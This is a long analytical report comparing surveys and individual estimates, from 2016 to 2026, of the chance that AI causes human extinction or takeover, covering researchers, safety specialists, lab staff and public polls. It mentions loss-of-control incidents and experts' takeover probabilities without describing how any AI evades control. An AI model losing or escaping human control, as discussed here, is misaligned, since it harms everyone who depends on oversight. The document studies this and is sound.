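A small difference in response rates could make estimates appear to rise when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 46% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted would put the risk at 10% or more, about the share in 2023. If 11% of that group and 9% of everyone else reply, 51% of the replies will put the risk at 10% or more. The overall response rate would be about 10%, which wouldn't reveal the difference between the groups.

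Grace's main defence in the AI Impacts FAQ is that her team works hard to prevent this. It writes to every author it can reach from the chosen venues, doesn't reveal the topic in the invitation, pays participants and sends many reminders. In 2023 it also looked up demographic details for many people who hadn't replied, to check whether respondents resembled them. On the response rate, she cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

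These precautions are sensible, and many surveys take fewer. But a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, and two groups can match on demographics and differ in how much they worry. Hiding the topic probably also works less well than it used to, because the paper on the first wave was among the most discussed scientific papers of 2017 and the 2023 results made headlines around the world. By December 2024, some researchers must have recognised the survey from the invitation.

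The answers themselves provide better evidence against the objection. If the fourth wave had attracted more anxious people, their other worries should have risen too, but the share who thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share who said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. This makes a general tilt towards anxious respondents less likely, though the sample could still include more people who worry about extinction in particular.

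People might also have started the survey and quit in annoyance when they saw questions about extinction. Grace has good evidence against this for 2023. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. In the worst case she tested, where everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question came from the least worried end of the sample, the median would have been 5%.

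The 2024 median may be more sensitive to who is in the sample. If the share of respondents who answered 10% or more on the general question was near the combined figure of 51%, adding back a few unworried people would return the median to 5%. The mean and the share at 10% or more would barely change, so they are better figures to quote for this wave, even though headlines use the median.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, isn't neutral about whether AI is dangerous. One post on its blog is titled "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". The critics in Scientific American thought this sort of outlook had shaped the questions. Grace replies that her team tested the questions on volunteers, who said aloud what they took each one to mean, and that half of the respondents consider everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentions extinction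 even as an example. AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions since 2016, so a slant in them might well raise every estimate, but it can't easily explain why estimates were level in 2023 and higher in 2024.

The wording matters more than Grace's defence might suggest. In 2023 the question about loss of control had a median answer of 10%, twice that of the general question, though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in its own poll. Adding a few words changed the researchers' median by as much as the passage of 14 months did, and changed their mean by more (3.2 points against 2.1).

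Answers to the timing questions are even more sensitive to wording. In 2023 researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation by 2116, though an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. By 2024 the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the remaining 56-year gap.

This supports the critics who think the figures are too poor to compare, at least for absolute levels of risk. Trends are safer to compare because AI Impacts keeps every version of its questions from one survey to the next.

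The respondents change between waves, however. The third wave went to authors who had published in the previous year, and the fourth to authors who had published in 2023. A student whose first paper came out in 2023 could take part only in the fourth. AI Impacts doesn't follow the same individuals, so some of the rise may come from newcomers who were more worried to begin with. This possibility matters for the claim that researchers changed their minds, but not for the field's overall opinion.

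Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the surveys. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks so, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it samples. The surveys could therefore understate a rise in risk estimates if company researchers are more worried than academics and have been dropping out of the sample. Field and colleagues found that 20 of their 25 interviewees, from companies and universities, considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the group is too small and select to show how far the missing answers would move the median. Safety specialists, who tend to give higher estimates than other researchers, also make up only a small part of the sample.

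### Other surveys of researchers

Only AI Impacts has asked published researchers the same question about extinction more than once over this period, so other surveys can only show whether its results look plausible.

According to Portfolio, only 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers in the UCL team's survey gave existential risk as their main concern. Grace has doubts about this survey because its response rate was 4%, the team chose whom to invite by a method she found opaque, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed responses.

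Even so, its result is consistent with AI Impacts' own. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Few of them would have named extinction if asked to name just one worry.

Smaller surveys from the autumn of 2026 are useful mainly because they followed that summer's incidents and warnings. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent 50 Nordic researchers and experts a questionnaire about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk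 was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought no one knew enough to give a number. Three professors from one university could easily distort an average of 50 people, and the newspaper has no earlier survey to compare this one with.

The survey that Sandle took as a sign of spreading unease is probably one by Cybernews, a technology news site, because its results match the ones he describes. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Preprints counted, so some may not have met AI Impacts' standard of publication at a leading venue.

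Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten of the 103 researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is lower than the 51% in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, but the question was different and the small sample gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. The result isn't evidence that researchers' estimates surged after the summer of 2026. Nearly half of those surveyed expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and about 10% expected an extremely bad one.

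When asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 38% of the researchers chose malicious uses such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. Structural effects, such as power concentrating in a few companies, were chosen by 28%, and fewer chose systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Researchers were more alarmed when Cybernews asked about AI that can improve itself. About 30% thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% thought it somewhat plausible. But people may call even a one-in-a-hundred chance "plausible", so these answers can't be converted into a probability.

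A majority of Cybernews' respondents wanted to slow down, with almost 40% favouring slower development of the most powerful models and 16% favouring a temporary halt. In December 2024, only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress. Part of the difference must come from the question, because AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general and Cybernews asked only about the most powerful models. If the rest is real, researchers' views on what to do about AI have changed faster than their estimates of the danger.

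## Whether safety specialists and laboratory staff moved further

At least one leading safety specialist, Paul Christiano, became much more alarmed in 2026, mainly because he now expects very powerful AI sooner. It is unknown whether specialists as a group moved further than other researchers, because the surveys of safety specialists asked different people different questions and included laboratory staff only as small subgroups. AI Impacts, by contrast, asks published researchers nearly the same questions in each wave.

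### Surveys of safety specialists

A May 2021 survey of about 117 people provides a starting point for this group. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked them how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety, and how likely it was because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first cause and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

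This wording covers some futures that few people would call a catastrophe. One respondent pointed out that it could describe either a ruined world or a future far better than the present that could have been better still, and answered 20% as a compromise between the two readings.

A survey of 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 got 75 replies. AI Impacts lists it as a study of which routes to catastrophe seemed most likely, but the organisers also asked for the overall chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which they defined as extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%.

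The most recent figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February, before the event, attendees estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

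| Fieldwork | Replies | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | 44 | Much worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | None | 30% | About 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The median rose by 15 points or fell by five, depending on which earlier survey is the starting point. But the two early surveys, only nine months apart, differ by 20 points. If the choice of respondents and wording can make that much difference, nobody can tell how much of the difference between 2021 and 2026 is a change of opinion.

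The 2020 survey also produced lower answers than Bensinger's, although its question should have produced higher ones because it included deliberate misuse of AI and wars made worse by it. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, whereas Bensinger let people enter any number.

Answers in Bensinger's survey also varied by employer. On the question about AI systems' behaviour, the median was 70% among staff of his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 26% among OpenAI staff. The institute's staff made up five of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Their larger share explains little of the gap between the two surveys, because respondents who named a different employer still had a median of 26%.

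The 2026 question could draw higher answers than both earlier ones because it doesn't mention AI, so respondents could include other dangers. One attendee was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. It could also draw lower answers because it sets a deadline and leaves out futures that are merely disappointing. The guest list is another problem. Critics said the organisers had invited people largely from one circle with similar views and left out others who work on the same risks, such as academics in machine learning.

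Some evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that specialists had become less worried about the classic scenario of a single hostile AI quickly taking over the world. In a 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of this risk since their first year in the field. The organisers warned that this might only mean respondents now thought other disasters were likely to happen first. Bensinger had guessed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of 19 respondents did. He thought the shortfall partly reflected a shift in the field, though it also made him doubt his original guess.

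According to a March 2023 essay on the SSC Podcast (2023), the average person working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) put the risk at about 30%. The figure matches one of Bensinger's medians and may come from his survey, so it isn't good evidence that specialists' views held steady after ChatGPT.

### Individuals who changed their figures

Following one person over time avoids changes in the sample. Christiano is the best case because he has given so many numerical estimates. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he helped invent the training technique behind ChatGPT and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

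In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives his other estimates from that year: a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period. The SSC Podcast essay had listed him at 10 to 20%. A journalist could therefore have quoted him at anything from 10% to 46% that year, depending on the question. Christiano added that his answer could be 33% one day and 66% the next.

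In 2023 he also thought the chance of an AI takeover might be 50% if nobody made any policy effort to prevent one. This is the most useful of his 2023 figures for comparison. In a series of lectures in November 2026, he said that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". The two estimates are close, and the conditions are similar though not identical.

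Christiano's view of timing has changed far more. In an earlier podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel describes Christiano's expectations for advanced AI as "relatively modest", with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. When Christiano returned to the podcast in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development did not slow down. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes him as saying the risk of losing control in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

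The new timing is enough to explain most of the alarm. Multiplying a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by a one-in-two chance that rushed development ends in takeover gives about a 17% chance of takeover in the next year. With his earlier timeline, the same calculation gives about 7.5% for the whole period up to 2030. The comparison is rough, since he may not have had the same level of AI in mind both times. But it shows how someone's estimate of near-term risk can rise steeply while he thinks rushed development is as dangerous as before.

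Christiano may also have become more pessimistic about the overall odds. His 2023 estimate of 22% took into account realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. In 2026 he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, but he didn't give a number for that case.

His September statement, quoted by Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, cited the recent growth in AI capabilities and "the continued difficulty of alignment". He feared that AI systems might soon automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement. He also thought that incidents involving AI agents had made the danger less theoretical. By November he had two further reasons: AI systems' performance in mathematics and computer science research, and data from Anthropic and the evaluation group METR that he took as consistent with the pace of AI progress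 having roughly doubled over the previous six to 12 months.

Geoffrey Irving, by contrast, changed the number he gives without changing his belief. Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, which relays a report by the British newspaper the Express, he settled some years ago on a range of 10% to 90% because he didn't think he could be more precise. He later decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of the range. He expects the figure to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity either survives superintelligence or doesn't.

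Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate the week his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His reason was that Anthropic still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligent AI, and he saw no clear sign that it would find one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own estimate, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from current models low. "More than 10%" is only a lower limit, so it would remain accurate even if his estimate rose from 15% to 60%.

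Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV. His concern predates that remark, as the Los Angeles Times points out that he and Yoshua Bengio have been warning about catastrophic risks for years. Dario Amodei's interest in the subject is older still. Chivers notes that he and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016. Bengio and Amodei also signed the 2023 extinction statement, but signing it doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was, so it can't be used to measure whether their estimates later changed.

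### Why individual figures don't add up to a group's view

The people in the news in the autumn of 2026 were answering different questions.

| Person | Date | Outcome | Horizon or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | No fixed date, realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | No policy effort to prevent it | About 50% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | AI built as fast and easily as possible | About 50% |
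| Christiano | November 2026 | Loss of control | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Irving | Autumn 2026 | Everyone dies | Mostly because of actions in the next few to ten years | About 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | All humans killed | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | All humans killed | Potentially within a decade | 10% |

Christiano's 10% covers a single year and Hubinger's covers ten, so Christiano's estimate implies a much more urgent risk. Time periods also get misreported. The Los Angeles Times correctly reports that Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, but the summary at the top of the article has "this decade", which shortens the period to a few years.

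Worried people also have more reason to speak up than people who think the risk is 1%, and journalists have more reason to call them. Suppose 100 specialists have held the same views for years, and 20 of them put the risk above 30%. If those 20 go public after an alarming incident, newspapers will report more high estimates from experts, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The September figures weren't high for the field, and "more than 10%" was far more surprising to the public than to Hubinger's colleagues. More than half of the safety researchers in Bensinger's 2021 subgroup had already given a risk above 10%, and three-quarters of the 2026 summit attendees gave 14% or more. The questions they answered covered longer periods and more outcomes than Hubinger's, so he may well be more worried than most of them.

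Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is one of the critiques of "seemingly precise and empirical claims" about catastrophic risk. Christiano partly agrees with these critiques, and told his lecture audience that any number is a subjective opinion. His figures can still show how his opinion changed, particularly when he explains why.

### What laboratory staff were willing to sign

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". CBS News reports that they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Los Angeles Times says they included co-founders of the laboratories.

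This looks like a big change from March 2023, when The Decoder took an early look at the pause letter and found three signatories from DeepMind and none from OpenAI. But the 2023 letter demanded that laboratories immediately stop training their most powerful systems, so employees who signed it would have been publicly opposing their employers' current work. The 2026 letter asked governments to help create ways to control the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times describes this as a call for a global slowdown, but a signatory could want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it yet.

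The letter also doesn't show how likely its signatories think a catastrophe is. An employee who puts the risk at 1% could sign because they consider that far too high, and one who puts it at 50% could refuse because they think the request is too weak. The number of signatures is good evidence that many employees will publicly support international action, but not that the typical employee's estimate has risen.

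Coxon's account of his former employers suggests that laboratory staff don't share a single view. He said that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that the stakes were well understood at Anthropic.

### Two wider panels of experts

In two larger studies in 2026, people with relevant expertise answered questions about catastrophe, but each study gives results for only one period and uses its own definition of catastrophe.

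*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds so that they could reconsider their views. The panel came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and on average gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

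"Catastrophic" harm had a much lower threshold here than extinction. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives as examples more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as privacy or democratic norms. A very destructive hurricane can do $100 billion in damage, so an expert could expect a catastrophe in this sense and see no danger of extinction. NDTV reported the finding as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, a few lines below Hinton's 10% chance of human extinction, although the two estimates are hardly comparable.

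The answer format may also have raised the estimates. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, asked the experts to divide 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. Still, the experts gave lower estimates for a scenario in which organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, MIT Sloan reports, only five of the 24 risks stayed at 10% or more, including AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 12%.

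The second study, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), surveyed US national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. It found that 40% of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least ten million people. The median answer must therefore have been below 5%. That is lower than the 10% that published researchers gave in 2024 for extinction or disempowerment, even though ten million deaths is far short of extinction. However, the researchers' question had no deadline.

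Respondents thought loss of control was much more likely, and a third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Apparently, many of them either don't think losing control of an AI system would lead to mass death or were imagining something smaller than humanity losing control of its future. People can also consider the risk of a catastrophe unacceptable even if they think it unlikely. For 61% of respondents, the probability of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the level at which they would question the pursuit of US leadership in AI.

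The survey closed before the summer's incidents involving loss of control. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that many respondents had already needed to update their predictions in the preceding months, and she was sure that the incidents would have influenced the results. The institute would need to ask a similar group the same questions to find out whether she is right.

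## Whether public fear rose between 2022 and mid-2026

The public probably became much more afraid of AI ending humanity between early 2022 and the spring of 2023. Concern then fell, but by April 2026 it had returned to about its level of three years earlier. Most of the evidence for the initial rise is British, while the evidence for the fall and recovery is American, because neither country has a large survey that asked the same question about extinction throughout the period. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare, and that most surveys cover a single date.

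### A fall and a recovery in the United States

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked in two polls in April 2023 and again that autumn, in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article by Nanji for a marketing trade site, gives the figure for late 2024. YouGov (2025) gives results for March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives the last result before that summer's incidents.

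| Fieldwork | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
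| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The wording of YouGov's 2023 and 2026 questions matches closely. YouGov wrote "AI" in 2023 and "artificial intelligence (AI)" in 2026, which is unlikely to matter. YouGov has also asked whether people are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, and 41% were, but that question doesn't name AI, so it doesn't belong in the series.

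The questions before this one changed more. In the large 2023 poll, it was the last of three questions. By April 2026, it followed more than two dozen others, and respondents had just considered ten possible harms from a list that included deepfakes, weapons and mental health problems. Thinking about those harms could have raised concern, but this is a weaker explanation for the rise since 2024, because the late 2024 poll seems to have used much of the same questionnaire. For example, YouGov asked in both polls how people felt about advances in AI, and 53% said they felt cautious in 2024 and 54% in 2026.

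Sampling error could also have affected the figures, since YouGov would have got slightly different results by questioning other people. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference and, for a share *p* of *n* respondents, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is 0.35 percentage points for the 46% in the large poll of April 2023 and 1.44 points for the 36% in late 2024. Squaring both standard errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.48 points for the gap between the two polls. The fall of ten points is therefore almost seven standard errors.

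The seven-point rise from late 2024 to June 2025 is less certain, because each poll had only about 1,110 respondents. The standard error of the difference is 2.07 points, so the rise is a little over three standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference of more than two standard errors would still appear about one time in 20.

These calculations treat every answer equally, but YouGov weights its answers. In the April 2026 poll the weights ran from about 0.05 to 5, so some people counted about a hundred times as much as others. Such uneven weighting makes a poll less precise. The simple formula gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.0 points for 1,099 people, but YouGov gives 3.8. If the other polls needed similar weighting, the fall would be only about five standard errors and the rise about 2.6. A gap of 2.6 standard errors would appear by chance about one time in 100, so the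 rise is still probably real.

No formula accounts for changes in the makeup of YouGov's volunteer panel. If more anxious people joined it between two polls, concern would seem to rise. Starting from the lowest figure in a series can also exaggerate a rise. But one odd sample can't explain the low point, since YouGov got 36% in late 2024 and 37% about three months later.

The figures rule out a large, steady climb from 2023 to 2026. Concern was one point lower in April 2026 than in April 2023, and after allowing for sampling error and weighting, the real change could be anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three. YouGov's 2025 article correctly reported an increase from March to June, but didn't mention that concern had been higher two years before.

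AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey of published researchers in December 2024, when YouGov was finishing the poll with its lowest figure for public concern. The two groups seem to have moved in opposite directions since the autumn of 2023. Researchers had become slightly more worried, while the share of Americans who were concerned had dropped by seven points.

Surveys have found more concern among people who are more familiar with AI, which doesn't support the explanation that concern dropped because people tried chatbots and found them harmless. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, according to Nanji, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% among everyone. Young people may account for some of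 this, because they were more worried than older people and probably use AI more. Even so, such high concern among the people most familiar with AI would be surprising if familiarity were reassuring.

Answers also changed among people who weren't concerned, which the totals don't show. The share of Americans who were "not at all concerned" fell from 23% in November 2023 to 16% in April 2026, while the share who weren't sure rose from 11% to 18%. Among people who gave a definite answer, concern therefore rose from about 48% to 54%. Some firm sceptics may have become less certain. But the 2026 questionnaire was longer, and fatigue might have made people more inclined to choose "not sure", so this is weaker evidence than a change in the totals would be.

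### The jump between 2022 and 2023

YouGov's British polling on extinction goes back further than its American series. From 2016, it asked Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list (YouGov, 2023). The share choosing robots or artificial intelligence was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in May 2023.

AI was the only cause on the list to rise over those 15 months. The increase, from 7% to 17%, is far too large to be chance. If each poll had only 1,000 respondents, it would be about seven standard errors before weighting. This is the strongest evidence that public fear of AI catastrophe grew after the 2022 baseline surveys.

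The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around 10%. AI seems to have moved up people's list of possible causes without making them think extinction was more likely. Even after the rise, AI was well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

YouGov published the 2023 result shortly after the extinction statement, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage, so the poll may have measured fear near its peak. Only a later answer to the same question could show whether the increase lasted. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out after a new series of warnings in September 2026, so it can't show how fear changed in between.

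In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult US citizens a version of the same question, and 16% put AI among their three most likely causes of extinction, about the same share as in Britain two years earlier (YouGov, 2025). The two polls were in different countries, so they don't show a trend. Two months before the US poll, 43% of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The August result suggests that many of them considered other dangers more likely.

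People can pick only three causes, so the result for AI depends partly on what else worries them. In that poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Republicans may have chosen AI more often only because they had more choices left.

Fewer people mention AI when they have to think of the dangers themselves, but the share who do has grown. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with public awareness of these dangers, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers, but doesn't count "technology". Otto reports that 7% mentioned AI by this measure in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. In a fourth survey, the share was 24%.

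The total increase, from 7% to 24%, is about six standard errors, assuming 300 people took part each time. The individual steps are less reliable, and the rise from 12% to 15% is only about one standard error. Otto calls the method rough and says that some participants clearly didn't take the questions seriously. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and may follow technology more closely than most people. Otto gives no date for the fourth survey, so its result may reflect the events of summer 2026. The series began shortly after ChatGPT's release, so the 7% might already include some people who had just heard about ChatGPT.

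The steady rise in Otto's figures may be compatible with the dip in YouGov's. Otto's third survey came about eight months before YouGov's low point, and opinion could have changed in between. The two questions also measure different things. Someone may hear for the first time that AI could wipe out humanity, decide it is nonsense, and still name it when asked for three possible causes of extinction because little else comes to mind. So awareness could keep spreading while the average person became less concerned.

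In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 people in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting, it estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, about the same share as would mention natural disasters. Climate change was mentioned by 58% and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction by 42%.

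This is about half the 17% YouGov got when AI was on its list, but because the questions were asked differently, the gap doesn't show that British fear halved in a year. Rethink Priorities suggests two ways in which listing AI could raise the figure. People might not think of AI themselves but find it plausible once they see it. Or they might think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, unless seeing it on a pollster's list makes it seem respectable. The effect may be larger than the gap between the two percentages, because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey named three dangers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average, so AI had more chances to be mentioned in the unprompted survey.

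Surveys that ask about extinction repeatedly are even scarcer in other countries. Rethink Priorities cites a single survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which about 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI without prompting. The idea had therefore reached some people outside the English-speaking countries, but one survey can't show whether their number was growing.

### Unease about AI in general

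Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has the most regular survey series, though its question isn't about catastrophe. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results for six years, the latest from a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026.

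| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | More concerned, adults under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Nearly all of the rise in general unease came between 2022 and 2023, at the same time as the jump in Britain. Unease then stayed at its new level, unlike American concern about extinction.

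General concern about AI and fear of extinction are worth separating because they vary with age in opposite directions. In 2023, Pew found that 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. In April of that year, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Many older people evidently disliked the spread of AI without fearing that it would kill everyone, while younger people were more open to using it but more worried about extinction.

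Young people have since become more uneasy too. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose by 16 points, while the overall share rose by one point. Worry about jobs may have contributed, since the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73% over the same period. Pew's main series could therefore rise even if fear of extinction did not.

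Concern within each political party can also change while the overall level stays flat. A Pew analysis reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in a June survey, apparently from 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. Since the total had barely changed since 2023, Republicans must have become less concerned, and Democrats probably more so. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a divide on extinction itself, but it came out after the summer of 2026.

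YouGov's figures on general attitudes changed much more than Pew's. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, while Pew's figure fell by one point between its 2024 and 2025 surveys. If both organisations were measuring the same general mood, their results should agree more closely, so the disagreement gives some support to critics who think the polls are too poor to compare.

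The difference between the Pew and YouGov results may be partly due to their questions. A person who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2024 and became very concerned in 2025 would give Pew the same answer both times. Pew asked how the use of AI in daily life makes people feel, while YouGov asked what AI would do to society.

Several unrelated worries about AI rose together in YouGov's polls between March and June 2025. The share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%, and about loss of human creativity from 44% to 49%. Concern about extinction rose by six points. Such similar increases suggest that attitudes to AI became more negative in general, or that the June sample was slightly more anxious. They give little reason to think that people had learned something new about extinction.

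The June sample probably wasn't a fluke, because all of these figures were about the same or higher in April 2026. Respondents also didn't choose the gloomier answer every time. They had become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but workers were no more worried about their own work. About 35% were concerned in July 2023 that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI, compared with 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026.

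### How much the fear matters to people

The Argument's poll is the best evidence that fear of extinction has little political influence. Jain reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

Only about 2% of voters can have both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues, since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly. That 2% is roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% ranked AI in their top two. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who thought AI likely to wipe out humanity seem to have been barely more inclined to prioritise it than other voters. Most of those who ranked AI in their top two were presumably concerned about something other than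 extinction, such as jobs.

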